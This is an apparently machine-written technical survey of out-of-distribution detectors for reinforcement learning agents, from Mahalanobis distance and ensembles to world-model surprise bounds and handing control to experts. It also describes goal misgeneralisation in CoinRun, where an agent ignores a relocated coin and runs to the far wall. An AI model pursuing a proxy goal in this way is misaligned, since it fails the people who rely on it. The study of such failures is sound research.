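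The guarantee requires the held-out states and the new state to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Frames from one game are not exchangeable, because each closely resembles the one before. A builder can avoid this problem by taking one random frame from each of many games, or by treating the highest score in a whole game as a single observation. This calibration controls only the false alarm rate. If OOD states get the same scores as normal ones, a detector calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate will flag 5% of each.

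### Nearest neighbours and Deep SVDD

The nearest-neighbour method stores the activations of all the reference states and scores a new state by the distance from its activations to the k-th closest stored vector, with k often between 1 and 50. It doesn't use a Gaussian model, so it can handle clusters of any number and shape and doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix. Storing 10,000 vectors of 512 activations takes about 20 megabytes, and a modern processor can compare a new state with all of them in a few milliseconds.

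The method uses straight-line distance, but it can adapt to the spread of the data because neighbours are further apart where data are sparse. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, reference states are about 29 times as dense around (3, 0) as around (0, 1.5). With a large sample, the distance to the k-th neighbour is therefore about five times as great at (0, 1.5), so the method ranks the two points in the same order as the Mahalanobis score. This works less well with hundreds of activations and a limited sample, because nearly all points are far from each other and activations with a large variance dominate the distances.

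In *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference*, Niihori, Nishino and colleagues value the method because it is flexible and interpretable. For an agent, an operator could check whether the closest stored frames are similar to the current one. Niihori and colleagues also note that the method doesn't measure how certain an alarm is, and they develop a statistical test that does.

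The reference and held-out sets need to come from different games. If the builder splits the frames of a single game at random, nearly every held-out frame will have a neighbour in the reference set recorded a fraction of a second earlier or later. The held-out scores will then be far too low, and so will any threshold based on them.

Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) learns new features for measuring distance. It trains a network φ to map the reference data as close as possible to a fixed point c, by minimising the average of ‖φ(x) − c‖². The input x can be the agent's observation or the activations of one of its layers. A new input's score is the squared distance between φ(x) and c. Training has a trivial solution in which φ maps every input to c, so the detector can't distinguish between inputs. Removing the network's bias terms and choosing a nonzero c prevents the simplest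 form of this solution.

Deep SVDD and PCA favour opposite directions. Suppose φ may only output a weighted sum of x and y, with weights whose squares add up to 1. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, the best solution is to output only y, because y varies less. The detector then flags (0, 1.5), which PCA missed, but gives a score of 0 to (30, 0), which is 15 standard deviations from the mean. A real Deep SVDD network is nonlinear and has many outputs, so it is harder to predict which unusual inputs it will miss. Researchers have tried the method on agents that play CoinRun.

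The choice of features can matter more than the choice of distance. In one set of tests by Mittag and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance and a density estimate both scored far below a detector based on forward reconstruction error. Those detectors worked on observations and transitions, so the result is limited evidence about distances between activations. Still, it suggests that the formula contributes little when its input doesn't reflect the fault.

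### Using distance to hand over control

Robots and industrial machines usually have continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, so the builder can't sort their states by action. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) fits a single Gaussian instead and uses the distance to decide when to switch away from a learned policy. The policy sets the strengths of 22 magnets that focus the beam in a simulated particle accelerator. When the squared distance passes a threshold, a method called extremum seeking takes over. It makes small changes to the magnets, measures whether the beam improves and adjusts them accordingly. Extremum seeking can cope with unfamiliar conditions because it doesn't rely on training, but with 22 magnets it is slow and may settle on a mediocre solution. To save time, it starts from the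 settings the learned policy recommends.

Saxena and Scheinker measure distance using a separate network rather than the policy's activations. This network, a variational autoencoder, compresses each beam profile of 16,000 numbers into three and reconstructs the profile from those three. Its training also pushes the three numbers towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which suits the Mahalanobis distance. They tried a version with two numbers, but it reconstructed the beam less accurately and its values were far from Gaussian. A separate network also needs only observations, which is an advantage because, as Müller and colleagues point out, a robot manufacturer may refuse access to the inside of the agent's network.

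To test the distance, Saxena and Scheinker moved one magnet by up to a metre, which never happened in training. The beam became irregular, and the distance rose from roughly 2–4 for most normal profiles to about 5–6. A threshold from the chi-squared table would have worked badly. For three Gaussian variables, the 95th percentile is 7.8 for the squared distance and 2.8 for the distance itself, so the worst profiles fall below the threshold if the reported values are squared, and many normal profiles exceed it if they are not. Saxena and Scheinker choose the threshold from the training distances and say it should be calibrated for each system.

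Saxena and Scheinker report no detection or false alarm rates and leave a test of the complete switching controller to future work, so we don't yet know whether using this signal to decide when to switch improves the beam. The autoencoder and the policy also trained on different data. Saxena and Scheinker made 700,000 profiles by randomly varying the magnets around an expert's settings and trained the autoencoder on 680,000 of them, whereas the policy trained on the beams that its own actions produced. A profile could therefore be normal for the autoencoder and new to the policy, or the reverse.

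*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) makes the opposite choice of features for a humanoid shop robot, measuring distance in the policy's own state encoder, the part of the network that turns the robot's state into the features the policy acts on. It models the training data as a mixture of several Gaussians and scores a new state by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest one. The argument for using the policy's encoder is that training makes it emphasise what matters for control and compress the rest, so the policy will probably handle a distant state badly. A small distance gives no assurance that the policy will handle the state well, because the encoder may have compressed something that matters in the new situation.

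*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Moletta, Welle et al., 2025) compared such distances with how well real robots performed. The policies learned by imitating human demonstrations rather than from reward, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning agents. In one task, a robot arm had 45 seconds to scoop rice from one bowl into another. A person watched the robot, took over when it was about to fail, and steered it back. The researchers then added these short corrections to the training data.

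They measured the unsquared robust Mahalanobis distance on the 1,056 numbers that encode the camera images and the arm's position for the policy. A policy trained on 20 demonstrations moved only 4.0 grams of rice on average and had the highest average distance. In one trial its distance peaked at about 160 after 25 seconds, when the spoon moved outside the target bowl and the robot got stuck for the rest of the trial. The two best policies had much lower distances throughout that trial, starting at about 40. For 1,056 Gaussian variables the 95th percentile is about 34, so a threshold from the table would have flagged even the best policies from the start.

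Among the better policies, distance was a poor indicator of performance. A policy trained on 60 full demonstrations moved 41.0 grams and one trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 corrections moved 49.2 grams, yet their distances were similar. This may be partly because each policy has its own encoder and reference data, so a distance of 40 does not necessarily mean the same thing for both. The weakest policy's high distances are also hard to interpret, because it had the fewest demonstrations from which to estimate a covariance matrix with more than half a million entries.

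Moletta and colleagues conclude that the distance is better at marking failures than at predicting how well a policy will do. They did not test an automatic alarm, and a person decided every takeover by eye. The distance for both good policies peaked near the end of the trial, probably because the arm stopped abruptly and shook the camera, and these peaks would have been false alarms. The distance also hardly changes while the camera image stays the same, so a robot stuck in a familiar position would keep a low distance.

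## Uncertain outputs and failed predictions as signs of novelty

A distance score compares an agent's activations with stored examples of normal ones. Other signs of novelty need stored examples only to set a threshold. The agent's action probabilities may be nearly even, different versions of its network may disagree about an action's value, or its prediction of the next observation may be wrong. These signals and distance scores can each catch changes that the other misses.

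### Entropy and logit scores

The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the available actions:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s).

The entropy is 0 if one action has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, log n, if all n actions are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum for the three actions in Pong is 1.10. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, and the earlier example of 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11 has an entropy of 0.77. A detector based on entropy would treat the second state as more novel.

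A simpler score is one minus the highest action probability, which gives 0.02 and 0.27 for the same two states. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the equivalent for image classifiers in 2016. The two scores usually rank states in a similar order, but they can disagree. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have a higher entropy than 0.5, 0.5 and 0 (0.95 versus 0.69) but a lower score on the simpler measure (0.4 versus 0.5).

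Logit scores use the network's outputs before the softmax. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 give the same probabilities as 12.0, 10.5 and 10.1. The largest logit and the energy score, which is based on the logarithm of the summed exponentials, both keep the overall level that the softmax discards. For a policy, this level may mean little, because training acts on the probabilities and does not directly constrain it. For a DQN agent, the largest output estimates the return, so a low value may only mean that the agent is about to lose. The YRC-Bench benchmark compares several logit scores with Deep SVDD.

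In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) proposed PEOC, a method that uses the entropy of an agent's policy as a novelty score. They reasoned that good play is rarely random, so successful training must lower the entropy in the states an agent trains on. If entropy stays high in other states, a threshold can separate them from the training states.

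Sedlmeier's team trained 40 PPO agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must reach a coin at the far right. Each agent trained for 2.5 million steps on its own set of four levels. Only eight reached the maximum return, and the team tested the method on those. Normal frames came from an agent's four training levels and OOD frames from newly generated levels, with about 10,000 of each.

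Entropy fell during training, as predicted, but the final policy's entropy was a weak novelty score, with a median AUROC of 0.63 and a range from 0.52 to 0.76. Three detectors fitted directly to the frames, without using the agent, had medians of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.69. The best result, a median of 0.74, came from the policy's entropy after its first update. That is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind PEOC, because training had hardly begun to lower the entropy at that point. Sedlmeier and colleagues suspected that the cause was how the network's features change during training.

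This early experiment used eight agents on one game. It counted every frame of a new level as OOD, although many of these frames look much like training frames, so even a good detector might have scored well below 1.

### Why a network can be confident in a state it has never seen

Training for reward adjusts the policy only in the states the agent visits. In other states, the action probabilities have no training target, so they depend on which features happen to activate.

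The output layer can turn unusual activations into a confident output. Ignoring bias terms, doubling every penultimate activation doubles every logit. Logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 become 4.0, 1.0 and 0.2, and the highest probability rises from 0.73 to 0.93. If the activations grow fivefold, it rises to 0.999 and the entropy falls from 0.77 to about 0.005. The Mahalanobis distance would normally increase sharply, but in this case an entropy detector would give the state a lower novelty score as its activations moved further from normal.

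The same thing can happen far from the training data in most common networks. Their units output either zero or a weighted sum, so as an input moves along a straight line, the logits eventually change at constant rates. One logit usually outgrows the others, and its probability approaches 1.

Confidence can also be justified in a new state. If the background of Pong changes colour but the ball is clearly above the paddle, "up" is still the right move. Conversely, a familiar state can have high entropy. While the ball is travelling towards the opponent, several moves may be equally good, and PPO often adds a small entropy bonus that keeps the policy from settling on one. Entropy therefore depends on how much the choice of action matters as well as on how familiar the state is.

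### Disagreement between versions of the network

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment or from information the agent doesn't receive, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data. A novelty detector should respond to epistemic uncertainty, but a single set of outputs doesn't show which kind it reflects.

One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to compare several versions of the network. Where training data were plentiful, the versions should have learned similar values. Elsewhere they are free to differ. With K versions, the novelty score for an action is the variance of their estimates:

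U(s, a) = (1/K) Σₖ (Qₖ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))²,

where Q̄ is their average. Suppose five versions estimate the value of moving up as 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0. The average is 2.0 and the variance is 0.004. In another state they estimate 0.5, 3.1, 1.2, 2.6 and 2.1. The average is 1.9, which looks just as ordinary, but the variance is 0.884.

The most direct way to get several versions is to train an ensemble of K networks from different random starting weights, which takes K times as much computation as training one. Bootstrap heads take less computation because K output layers share the same hidden layers, with each head trained on its own random selection of the data. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network and computes the output several times, switching off a different random set of units each time, so that each pass acts as a slightly different network. DropConnect switches off individual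 weights instead of units.

In *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues compared bootstrap heads with dropout. Their bootstrap network had two shared hidden layers of 64 units and ten heads. In one version, each head had a 70% chance of training on any given example. In another, every head trained on all the examples. A further variant added the output of a fixed random network to the heads. The dropout network learned its own dropout rates and used 40 or 80 forward passes per state.

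One test environment was a grid with two rooms. During training, the agent started in the left part and the goal was in the right part. Each of seven altered versions moved the start one column further right and the goal one column further left than the one before. The bootstrap methods detected OOD situations reliably, but the dropout method did not. The detection threshold was the average uncertainty in training plus one standard deviation. If the uncertainty scores followed a Gaussian distribution, about 16% of normal states would exceed this threshold, far too many for an alarm that runs at every step.

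There is a plausible reason for dropout to perform poorly. Suppose it acts only on the penultimate layer, switches off each unit with probability p, and scales up the remaining activations to compensate. The variance of an output is then

(p/(1 − p)) Σᵢ wᵢ²fᵢ²,

where fᵢ is a unit's activation and wᵢ is its weight. The amount of training data near the current state doesn't appear in this expression. A new state that leaves most units inactive has a low variance, and a familiar state that activates many units has a high one.

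Bootstrap heads have a different weakness, which is that they all receive the same activations from the shared layers. If something new, such as the burning hillside, doesn't change those activations, the variance between the heads doesn't change. Separately trained networks avoid this problem unless they all learn to filter out the same thing.

In 2021, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro benchmarked ensembles, dropout and DropConnect on CartPole, Pong and Pendulum (in which the agent swings a pole upright). They changed physical quantities such as gravity and pole length by factors of up to 20, and added noise or blur to the Pong screen. They concluded that ensembles worked best on CartPole and Pong and varied least between repeated trials, while dropout was best on Pendulum.

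The benchmark's headline figures are the best of several trials, and the averages are closer together. When the CartPole pole was four times its normal length, the best AUROC was 0.993 for the ensemble and 0.987 for DropConnect, but their averages over five trials were 0.883 and 0.880. Many of the figures are also not directly comparable. On CartPole, the selection of changes reported differs for each method. On Pendulum, the same three changes are reported for dropout and DropConnect, but different ones for the ensemble. On Pong, the ensemble had a clear advantage for motion blur, with best scores of 0.910 and 0.707 at one setting, but the two were almost level for the strongest random noise, at 0.831 and 0.828. These results give early support for ensembles, but not a firm ranking.

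Disagreement also ignores what happened next, which is important evidence. Mittag and colleagues compared 15 detectors, including a group of models that predict the next state from the current state and action. Scoring by how much the models disagreed gave an average AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.911 when scoring by how far a single model's prediction was from the actual next state.

### Failed predictions in a world model

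Some agents already contain a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change in response to the agent's actions. The agent can train on simulated experience generated by this model. In DreamerV2, an agent of this type, a vector h summarises past observations and actions, and a code z describes the current image x. The policy receives h and z instead of the image.

The network computes two probability distributions over z. One uses only the history h, and so amounts to a prediction made before the image arrives. The other uses both h and x. The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, defined as

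KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(z) log(P(z)/Q(z)).

It is zero if the two distributions match and large if Q gives a low probability to values that are likely under P. During training, DreamerV2 reduces this gap as well as its errors in reconstructing images and predicting rewards. After training, a large gap means the image differed from what the model predicted from the history.

Such a gap still needs a threshold. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, compute one from the model itself at every step, so that nobody has to tune it. They feed the model an empty history, h₀, and treat a state as normal if

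KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)].

The left side is the surprise, the gap between the prediction and the code computed from the real image. On the right, the first term is the error of a guess that uses neither history nor image, and the second is the error of a guess that uses the image alone. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the terms in log p(z | h, x) and leaves the average of log(p(z | h₀, x)/p(z | h₀)) under the full distribution. This limit is how much the image alone helps determine the code. An alarm means that the error of the prediction from history is larger than the improvement the image alone gives over a guess that uses neither.

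Suppose z has only two values, "car ahead" and "no car". With both history and image, the model gives "car ahead" a probability of 0.9. With history alone it gives 0.8, with the image alone 0.7, and with neither 0.5. The surprise is 0.04 and the limit is 0.37 − 0.12 = 0.25, so the detector raises no alarm. If the history alone had given "car ahead" a probability of 0.1, the surprise would have been 1.76, far above the limit. A novelty can also lower the limit. If the image is so strange that the guess based on it is worse than the guess based on nothing, the limit is negative. The detector then always raises an alarm, because the surprise is a KL divergence and can't be negative.

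The inequality is a rule of thumb, with no guarantee about false alarms. The formal argument for it assumes that training has reduced the surprise to zero and that the model is exactly right. At the start of training on MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, the rule classified everything as novel, and it became usable only as the predictions improved.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the bound on a MiniGrid task with a locked door, four Atari games, and four simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, which the agents played from camera images. They trained an agent in the normal environment, froze it, and recorded 300 episodes in each altered version. They compared the bound with two baselines, both of which require a tuned threshold. PP-MARE reconstructs one image from the code predicted from history and another from the code computed from the real image, then measures the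 average difference between their pixels. RIQN, Danesh and Fern's detector, uses a separate group of recurrent networks to predict the next observation and adds up the prediction errors over time.

The bound had a false alarm rate of at most 1% in every normal environment. PP-MARE's rate was at most 4%, while RIQN averaged 31% on Atari and 28% on the control tasks. If these are rates per decision, even a 1% rate could produce nine false alarms a minute for an Atari agent.

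The table shows selected results, including some of the worst for the bound. Each cell gives the average error in detection time, in steps, followed by the AUROC. The AUROC for the bound uses only the surprise, not the limit.

| Altered environment | KL bound | PP-MARE | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, invisible cars | ≤0.01; ≥0.99 | 2.3; ≥0.99 | 2.9; 0.94 |
| Seaquest, changed gravity | 45.8; 0.95 | 24.1; 0.88 | 157.3; 0.39 |
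| Boxing, one-arm version | 52.6; 0.71 | 22.5; 0.61 | 347.5; 0.51 |
| CartPole, light noise | 24.1; 0.85 | 61.3; 0.60 | 3.7; ≥0.99 |
| Walker, light noise | 17.6; 0.57 | 50.9; 0.41 | 2.7; 0.88 |
| Quadruped, high damping | 112.9; 0.51 | 52.9; 0.42 | 103.0; 0.49 |

On Atari, the surprise separated normal from altered play at least as well as RIQN in all 12 tests. RIQN had the higher AUROC in 7 of the 24 control tests, including all four with light noise. Some of RIQN's quick alarms may be luck, since it had a false alarm rate of 68% on normal CartPole, but its high AUROC there doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. No method detected the change in damping on the quadruped robot.

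The method also depends on the type of world model. With IRIS, which uses a transformer, the AUROCs on Freeway fell to between 0.68 and 0.88. Diffusion models that generate the next image directly have no code z to compare, so Zollicoffer's team used the pixel difference instead and got about 0.98.

A further test shows how the policy limits what a world model learns. In the MiniGrid task, the agent always walked through the door from left to right, so it rarely saw the door from the other side. The researchers then disabled the goal and counted only contact with this fake goal as novel. The detector often raised alarms when the agent turned back and looked through the open door, and its accuracy was 49%. When they trained an agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 91%. The view through the door had always been possible, so whether those alarms were false depends on whether "novel"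 means new to the environment or new to the agent.

In the same experiments, Zollicoffer and colleagues plotted the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over actions, against the world model's surprise at several stages of training. They found only a weak relationship and concluded that the policy alone may not be enough to reveal a novel transition. The policy received the same codes that the detector used to compute surprise, so the information was available in the agent but hardly affected the policy's entropy.

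### Following observations over time

Other detectors ignore the agent's network and analyse the sequence of observations. DEXTER, which Nasvytis and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the last ten values of each observed quantity, such as the angle of a pole. It computes hundreds of statistics from each window, including the number of peaks, the median and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest, a collection of trees that split the data at random points, then scores each window's statistics. An unusual window tends to end up alone after a few splits, so a short path through the trees gives a high score. DEXTER uses one forest per quantity and averages their scores.

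A variant called DEXTER+C adds up the evidence with a method known as CUSUM. At each step it updates a running total,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā),

where Aₜ is the current score and Ā is the average score in normal play. If normal scores average 0.4 and a fault raises them to 0.5, no single score may stand out, but after 30 steps the total has grown by about 3.

Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER for noise that becomes correlated over time, like the effect of a smudge on a camera lens. On CartPole with medium noise, DEXTER+C raised an alarm after 13 steps on average, compared with 133 for a version of PEDM that also used CUSUM. PEDM detected severe changes that affect every transition faster than DEXTER+C did. When strong random noise disturbed the agent's actions, PEDM took 1.7 steps and DEXTER+C took 69.

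*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Kanade and colleagues, 2025) replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics per window with two. The first is the window's average, and the second measures how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones, as s · exp(−d/σ²), where d is the sum of squared differences and s and σ are constants. Training took about 2 seconds, versus 20 minutes for DEXTER and 4 minutes for PEDM. The table shows AUROCs on CartPole and on Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target.

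| Change | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, medium sensor noise becomes correlated | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Reacher, medium sensor noise becomes correlated at every second step | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Reacher, medium noise in the dynamics becomes correlated | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Reacher, minor noise in the actions | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Reacher, severe noise in the actions | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

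In the 12 tests with correlated sensor noise, DEEDEE beat DEXTER in six, tied in one and lost in five. In the 12 with correlated noise in the dynamics, it won ten. Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why two statistics that ignore the order of earlier values can detect a change in correlation over time. One possible explanation is that correlation makes the window averages vary more. Independent errors largely cancel over ten readings, so their average has a standard deviation about 0.32 times that of a single error. If the errors keep the same size but successive ones have a correlation of 0.95, the figure is about 0.92, nearly three times as large.

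These AUROCs compare scores within episodes, so upward drift may have inflated them. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag et al., July 2026) used clean twins and a single lunar lander agent. PEDM had the highest average AUROC over nine faults (0.874), followed by a simple set of time-series statistics (0.839). The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.649, but it was computed from the lander's state, not the agent's activations.

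Although PEDM ranked states well, its alarms were among the slowest. Its average delay was 272 steps out of a possible 334, compared with 49 for the time-series statistics. PEDM was slow because the alarm threshold was strict. It was set at the highest score in normal data, and PEDM's scores often did not exceed it even when they were clearly above those of the clean twin.

In the larger comparison, from November 2026, Mittag and colleagues tested DEXTER alongside their own detector, action-conditioned transition irreversibility (ACTI). ACTI trains one small network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict the current state from the next one. It subtracts the log-likelihood of the backward prediction from that of the forward prediction. The idea was that transitions that are merely hard to predict should be hard in both directions, so subtracting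 would cancel out the difficulty and leave only real anomalies. ACTI compares the result with its normal value at that point in an episode and averages the last 20 deviations.

ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER. On average, ACTI raised its first alarm after 11.1 steps and PEDM after 12.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. ACTI's advantage was largest for the weakest faults, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM 0.827. ACTI took 1.7 microseconds to score a transition, while PEDM took 222.

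The backward model proved unnecessary. A version with only the forward model had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend that version. The improvement came from averaging over recent steps, correcting for the stage of the episode, and using the action. Using the action raised the AUROC by only 0.010 but shortened the delay by about six steps.

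The figure of 0.958 covers the four faults that produced a steadily increasing effect in all six environments: random sensor noise, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in the readings, and a stuck actuator. It excludes delayed observations, for which ACTI scored only about 0.68 on the lunar lander and a small version of Breakout.

### What a score on single states misses

Delayed observations illustrate a general limit of scores computed from one state at a time. If a fault leaves the distribution of individual states unchanged, such a score has the same distribution before and after the fault, so its AUROC is 0.5, however well it describes normal states. Readings that arrive in the wrong order can leave the state distribution unchanged, and a change in gravity does so at first. Noise that becomes correlated without getting larger changes it only slightly.

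Comparing a state with the previous state and action helps, but not always enough. PEDM, which uses both, had the best AUROC for the lander's altered main engine, 0.636. In the later comparison, ACTI reached about 0.90 for a similar fault in Breakout, where PEDM scored 0.60. But no detector exceeded 0.65 on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed arm.

DEXTER, DEEDEE, PEDM, RIQN and ACTI use observations, in some cases with actions, rather than the agent's activations. Any networks they contain are separate from the agent. Policy entropy and disagreement between heads use the agent's outputs, which depend on its hidden activations but reduce them to a few numbers. The KL bound uses internal activations, but they belong to a world model that has learned to predict images as well as rewards. Its success therefore doesn't show that a policy trained only for reward would retain the same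 information.

A detector that uses a policy's activations could apply the methods that track observations over time. Averaging its distance scores across steps would reduce random variation but would not reveal a fault that leaves the distribution of those scores unchanged. To catch such a fault, the detector would have to model how activations normally change from one step to the next, and the activations would have to contain enough information about the observations to distinguish an abnormal sequence from a normal one.

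## Whether a trained network represents what is new

A detector can only find a change that alters the activations it reads. One way to test whether a change alters a trained agent's activations is to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In the standard example, an agent trains on CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the far right. Running to the right earns the same reward as going for the coin, so training can't separate the two goals. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still gets past the obstacles, but it tends to jump over the coin and continue to the far wall.

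A person would see the misplaced coin at once, and an agent that misses it gets no reward. But as in the altered Amidar games, only the arrangement of familiar objects is new.

### Asking for help with a misplaced coin

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors would detect a change in the coin's position. They trained one agent with PPO on ordinary CoinRun and another, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 random seeds of the game with randomly placed coins. Whenever a detector's score passed its threshold, the expert chose the agent's next action only. The reward for an episode was 10 if the agent reached the coin and 0 if it hit a monster or ran out of time.

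Trinh's team plotted the average reward against the share of steps on which the expert acted, because the cost of an expert's time varies too much between applications to set a single price. One detector beats another if it leads to a higher average reward with the same amount of expert help. Unlike the AUROC, this measure gives credit for alarms at moments when an expert is useful, whether or not those moments are novel.

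Five of the scores came from the policy's outputs: the highest action probability, the highest logit, the probability of the action the agent sampled, the logit of that action, and the entropy. Two more came from Deep SVDD, the detector that learns to map normal data close to one point. One model received the raw image and the other the agent's penultimate activations. All the thresholds were percentiles of scores from ordinary CoinRun.

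Every detector improved on the agent playing alone. This was easy to do, because the expert had trained on these levels and almost any help from it was likely to be useful. The five output scores did about equally well. Deep SVDD did barely better than these on images and clearly better on activations. Trinh and colleagues suggest the image version struggled because the coin covers few pixels, while the background, the ground and the monsters cover many.

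The random baseline, which called the expert with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat all five output scores and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Its calls did not depend on what was on the screen, so their AUROC is 0.5 by construction. The extra reward is therefore no evidence that any of the seven detectors had detected the coin.

Timing probably explains why random calls did so well. The output scores mostly called the expert after the agent had reached the far wall, and seldom when the coin came into view. Random calls are spread over the whole level. Suppose the coin is in view for 20 steps before the agent passes it. An expert that acts on a random 10% of steps will act about twice during those 20 steps on average, and has an 88% chance of acting at least once. A detector that uses the same number of expert steps, but all at the wall, gives the expert no chance to collect the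 coin.

The alarms at the wall were late, but they may not have been false. In training, the episode ends when the agent touches the coin at the far right, so the agent never stands there with no coin in sight. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realises the coin is missing, but this fits poorly with their later conclusion that it doesn't represent the coin at all. A simpler explanation is that the agent had hardly any experience at the wall, so training never pushed its action probabilities there towards a clear choice.

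Another of their results suggests that the outputs changed little. When they set the threshold to flag p% of steps in ordinary CoinRun, the agent asked for help on very nearly p% of steps in the altered game. This overall rate could hide a short burst of requests around the coin, since most frames of an altered level look ordinary. But when Trinh's team examined the episodes, they found that the agent using Deep SVDD on activations asked for help throughout the level, with no visible connection to the coin.

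### Two helpers trained on the altered levels

Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the altered levels to find out how much better a detector could have done. A helper is a small policy that chooses whether the agent or the expert acts. Each learned by PPO from the same reward for reaching the coin. One received the image and the other received the agent's penultimate activations. Neither would be usable in practice, because a developer who had the altered levels could train the agent on them.

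Both helpers did far better than every detector and the random baseline, and even better than the expert playing alone on the kind of level it had trained on. The helper with images called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper with activations called the expert on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and on 13.4% when it was absent. It mostly called the expert near ledges, where the expert could decide whether and how far to jump. This strategy worked without any information about where the coin was, because the coin was often on a ledge in these levels.

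Trinh and colleagues infer that the penultimate layer does not represent the coin. During PPO training, the agent could earn full reward by running right and avoiding obstacles, so it did not need a feature for the coin. If they are right, the coin is like the burning hillside, and replacing Deep SVDD with a better formula would make no difference.

The contrast between the helpers supports this view. They had the same reward and expert, but only the one with images learned to respond to the coin. However, the inference relies on the helpers' behaviour, and they learned to maximise reward, not to report whether a coin was in view. Once a helper had found the ledge strategy, it could gain little more reward by using a faint signal about the coin. The helper with images could also learn its own visual features, whereas the other had to use a fixed set.

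The figures of 6.1% and 13.4% also don't establish whether the activations contain any information about the coin. The helper's decisions were related to the coin's presence, though in the opposite direction from the one a coin detector would need. That relationship might exist only because scenes with a coin differ from scenes without one in other ways, such as how close the agent is to a ledge.

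A more direct test would be a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a frozen network. A researcher could take frames from the altered levels, make a copy of each with the coin erased, and train a probe to distinguish the two versions using only the penultimate layer's activations. Because the versions would differ only in the coin, the probe couldn't rely on ledges. If it did no better than chance on new levels, the layer would contain no information about the coin that the probe could use. If the two versions gave identical activations, the layer would contain no information about the coin at all.

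Even a successful probe would not guarantee a working detector. The coin appears at the end of every training level, so a feature that responds to coins is also active in normal play. The new situation is a coin without the far wall. If the layer has one unit for the coin and another for the wall, their activations rise and fall together in training, and a Mahalanobis score would be high when only one rose. If training has merged them into a single unit for the end of the level, a coin in the middle may produce a value that also occurs in ordinary frames.

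### Coin and cheese features in similar agents

Trinh's team examined one layer of one agent. Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network respond to, have found features for the goal object in similar agents.

In 2020, one group analysed a CoinRun agent that had trained with PPO for about two billion steps and failed about one level in 200. Here too, the coin was always at the end of the level. The network took a single 64 × 64 image and had five convolutional layers, which slide filters over the image like the early layers of the Pong network, followed by two hidden layers of 256 and 512 units. The researchers broke down the activity of the third convolutional layer into a small number of directions and looked at which image patches activated each direction most strongly. One direction responded to coins, and others responded to buzzsaws, enemies and the ends of platforms.

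The coin feature also seems to have influenced the agent's outputs. The researchers traced the value estimate back to this layer and found that coins usually raised it. In one case, the estimated chance of completing the level rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misclassified a curved, yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as a coin.

They had stronger evidence for the hazard features than for the coin, because they tested only the hazard features by editing the network. When they removed the buzzsaw direction, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and the other kinds of failure hardly changed. The coin's separate effect is also hard to establish, because a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by two percentage points there, the network could add one point for the coin and one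 for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall, and its estimates would be the same throughout training.

PPO can produce a coin feature even when the coin never moves, but it may not do so reliably. The researchers also trained agents on different numbers of levels and rated how consistently each feature picked out the same kind of object. Averaged over two agents and two raters, 20% of features were rated interpretable with 100 training levels and 84% with 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the researchers called them illustrative. With 100 levels, the features they found tended to pick out irrelevant background objects.

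The layer also matters. The clearest object features were in the third of the five convolutional layers, and the later ones seemed to mix objects in ways that were hard to decipher. A network could therefore represent the coin in a middle layer but not in its penultimate layer. Trinh and colleagues' conclusion would then hold for the layer they used but not for the agent as a whole.

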